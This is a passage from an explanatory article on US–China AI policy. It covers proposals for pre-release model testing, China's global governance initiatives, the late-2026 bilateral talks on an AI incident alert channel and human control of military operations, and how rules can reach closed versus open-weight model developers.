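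The argument is reasonable against a rule that would use up most of the lead, but many proposals would use up much less. Clark describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and a legal requirement could follow once the tests had proved effective. Chinese rivals might gain up to a month in the market, but American companies could keep training their next models in the meantime.

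China's own rules also weaken the argument. Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots and pass security assessments for years, while their lag behind US developers has shortened. This shows that regulated companies can keep up, but it doesn't prove that strict safety tests would impose little burden, because China's rules deal largely with political content.

The rivalry seems to affect which rules Washington chooses more than how many it makes. Officials have repeatedly tightened chip controls and have restricted an American model at a few hours' notice, because they could present these measures as ways to keep technology from China. A rule to protect Americans from an American company's mistakes is harder to defend that way.

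### What China proposes for the world

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, for testing based on a system's level of risk, and for humans to stay in control. China also wants the United Nations to play a central role and opposes "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn.

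These proposals serve China's interests, because poorer countries that want access to AI are potential customers for Chinese models and potential allies against export controls. The proposals also have substance, and their risk-based tests resemble what many Western experts want. But they set no limit on how powerful a model may be and include no inspections that would let one country check another, so they would do little to make either side in the two-player example more confident that the other was being careful.

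Washington has rejected the UN approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed centralised international control of AI. Hassabis would also start with American standards and hope other countries adopted them. Direct talks between the American and Chinese governments are therefore the most likely route to any agreement.

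### The talks in late 2026

Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, with chip export controls kept off the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Less than a week later, after the three-day Washington summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and an incident-reporting channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important.

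The two governments announced nearly identical terms but gave the talks different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are only about systems more capable than people.

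In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Those details matter because a company may not want its government to tell a rival about a dangerous flaw, and a government may suspect that a warning is a trick.

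Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on foreign data centres took effect. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. That pledge is broader than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it leaves open what counts as "major" and how much a person must do to be involved. Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise, since the same weapon can run with or without a person approving each strike.

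The agreement is still useful because both governments can keep it without giving up much. Each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war, so they don't need much trust to make the promise. They have not agreed to slow AI development, where each would lose more if the other cheated. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Rules for a few companies

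Governments can require the makers of closed models to check who their customers are, block dangerous requests and report misuse. In June, the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 worldwide with a single letter. No government could shut down Kimi K3 this way, because its weights are public.

Open-weight models near the frontier make many safeguards temporary. If American companies put a new hacking capability behind strict checks, the recent lag between frontier and open-weight models suggests that an open-weight model will offer it without those checks in four to seven months, so a rule that assumes the checks will last is likely to fail.

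Some rules would still work. Most people will use a model as large as K3 through a hosting company, and governments can require these companies to monitor their customers. Monitoring would miss a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal group with its own servers, and it would work less well for smaller models.

Rules on training and on the decision to publish would reach further, because only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can build a model near the frontier. Beijing, unlike Washington, can make Z.ai test a model before publishing its weights. If both governments required rigorous tests of hacking and biology capabilities before anyone published a frontier model's weights, the requirement would cover almost every model that matters. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent hoped to do, would be a start, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails.
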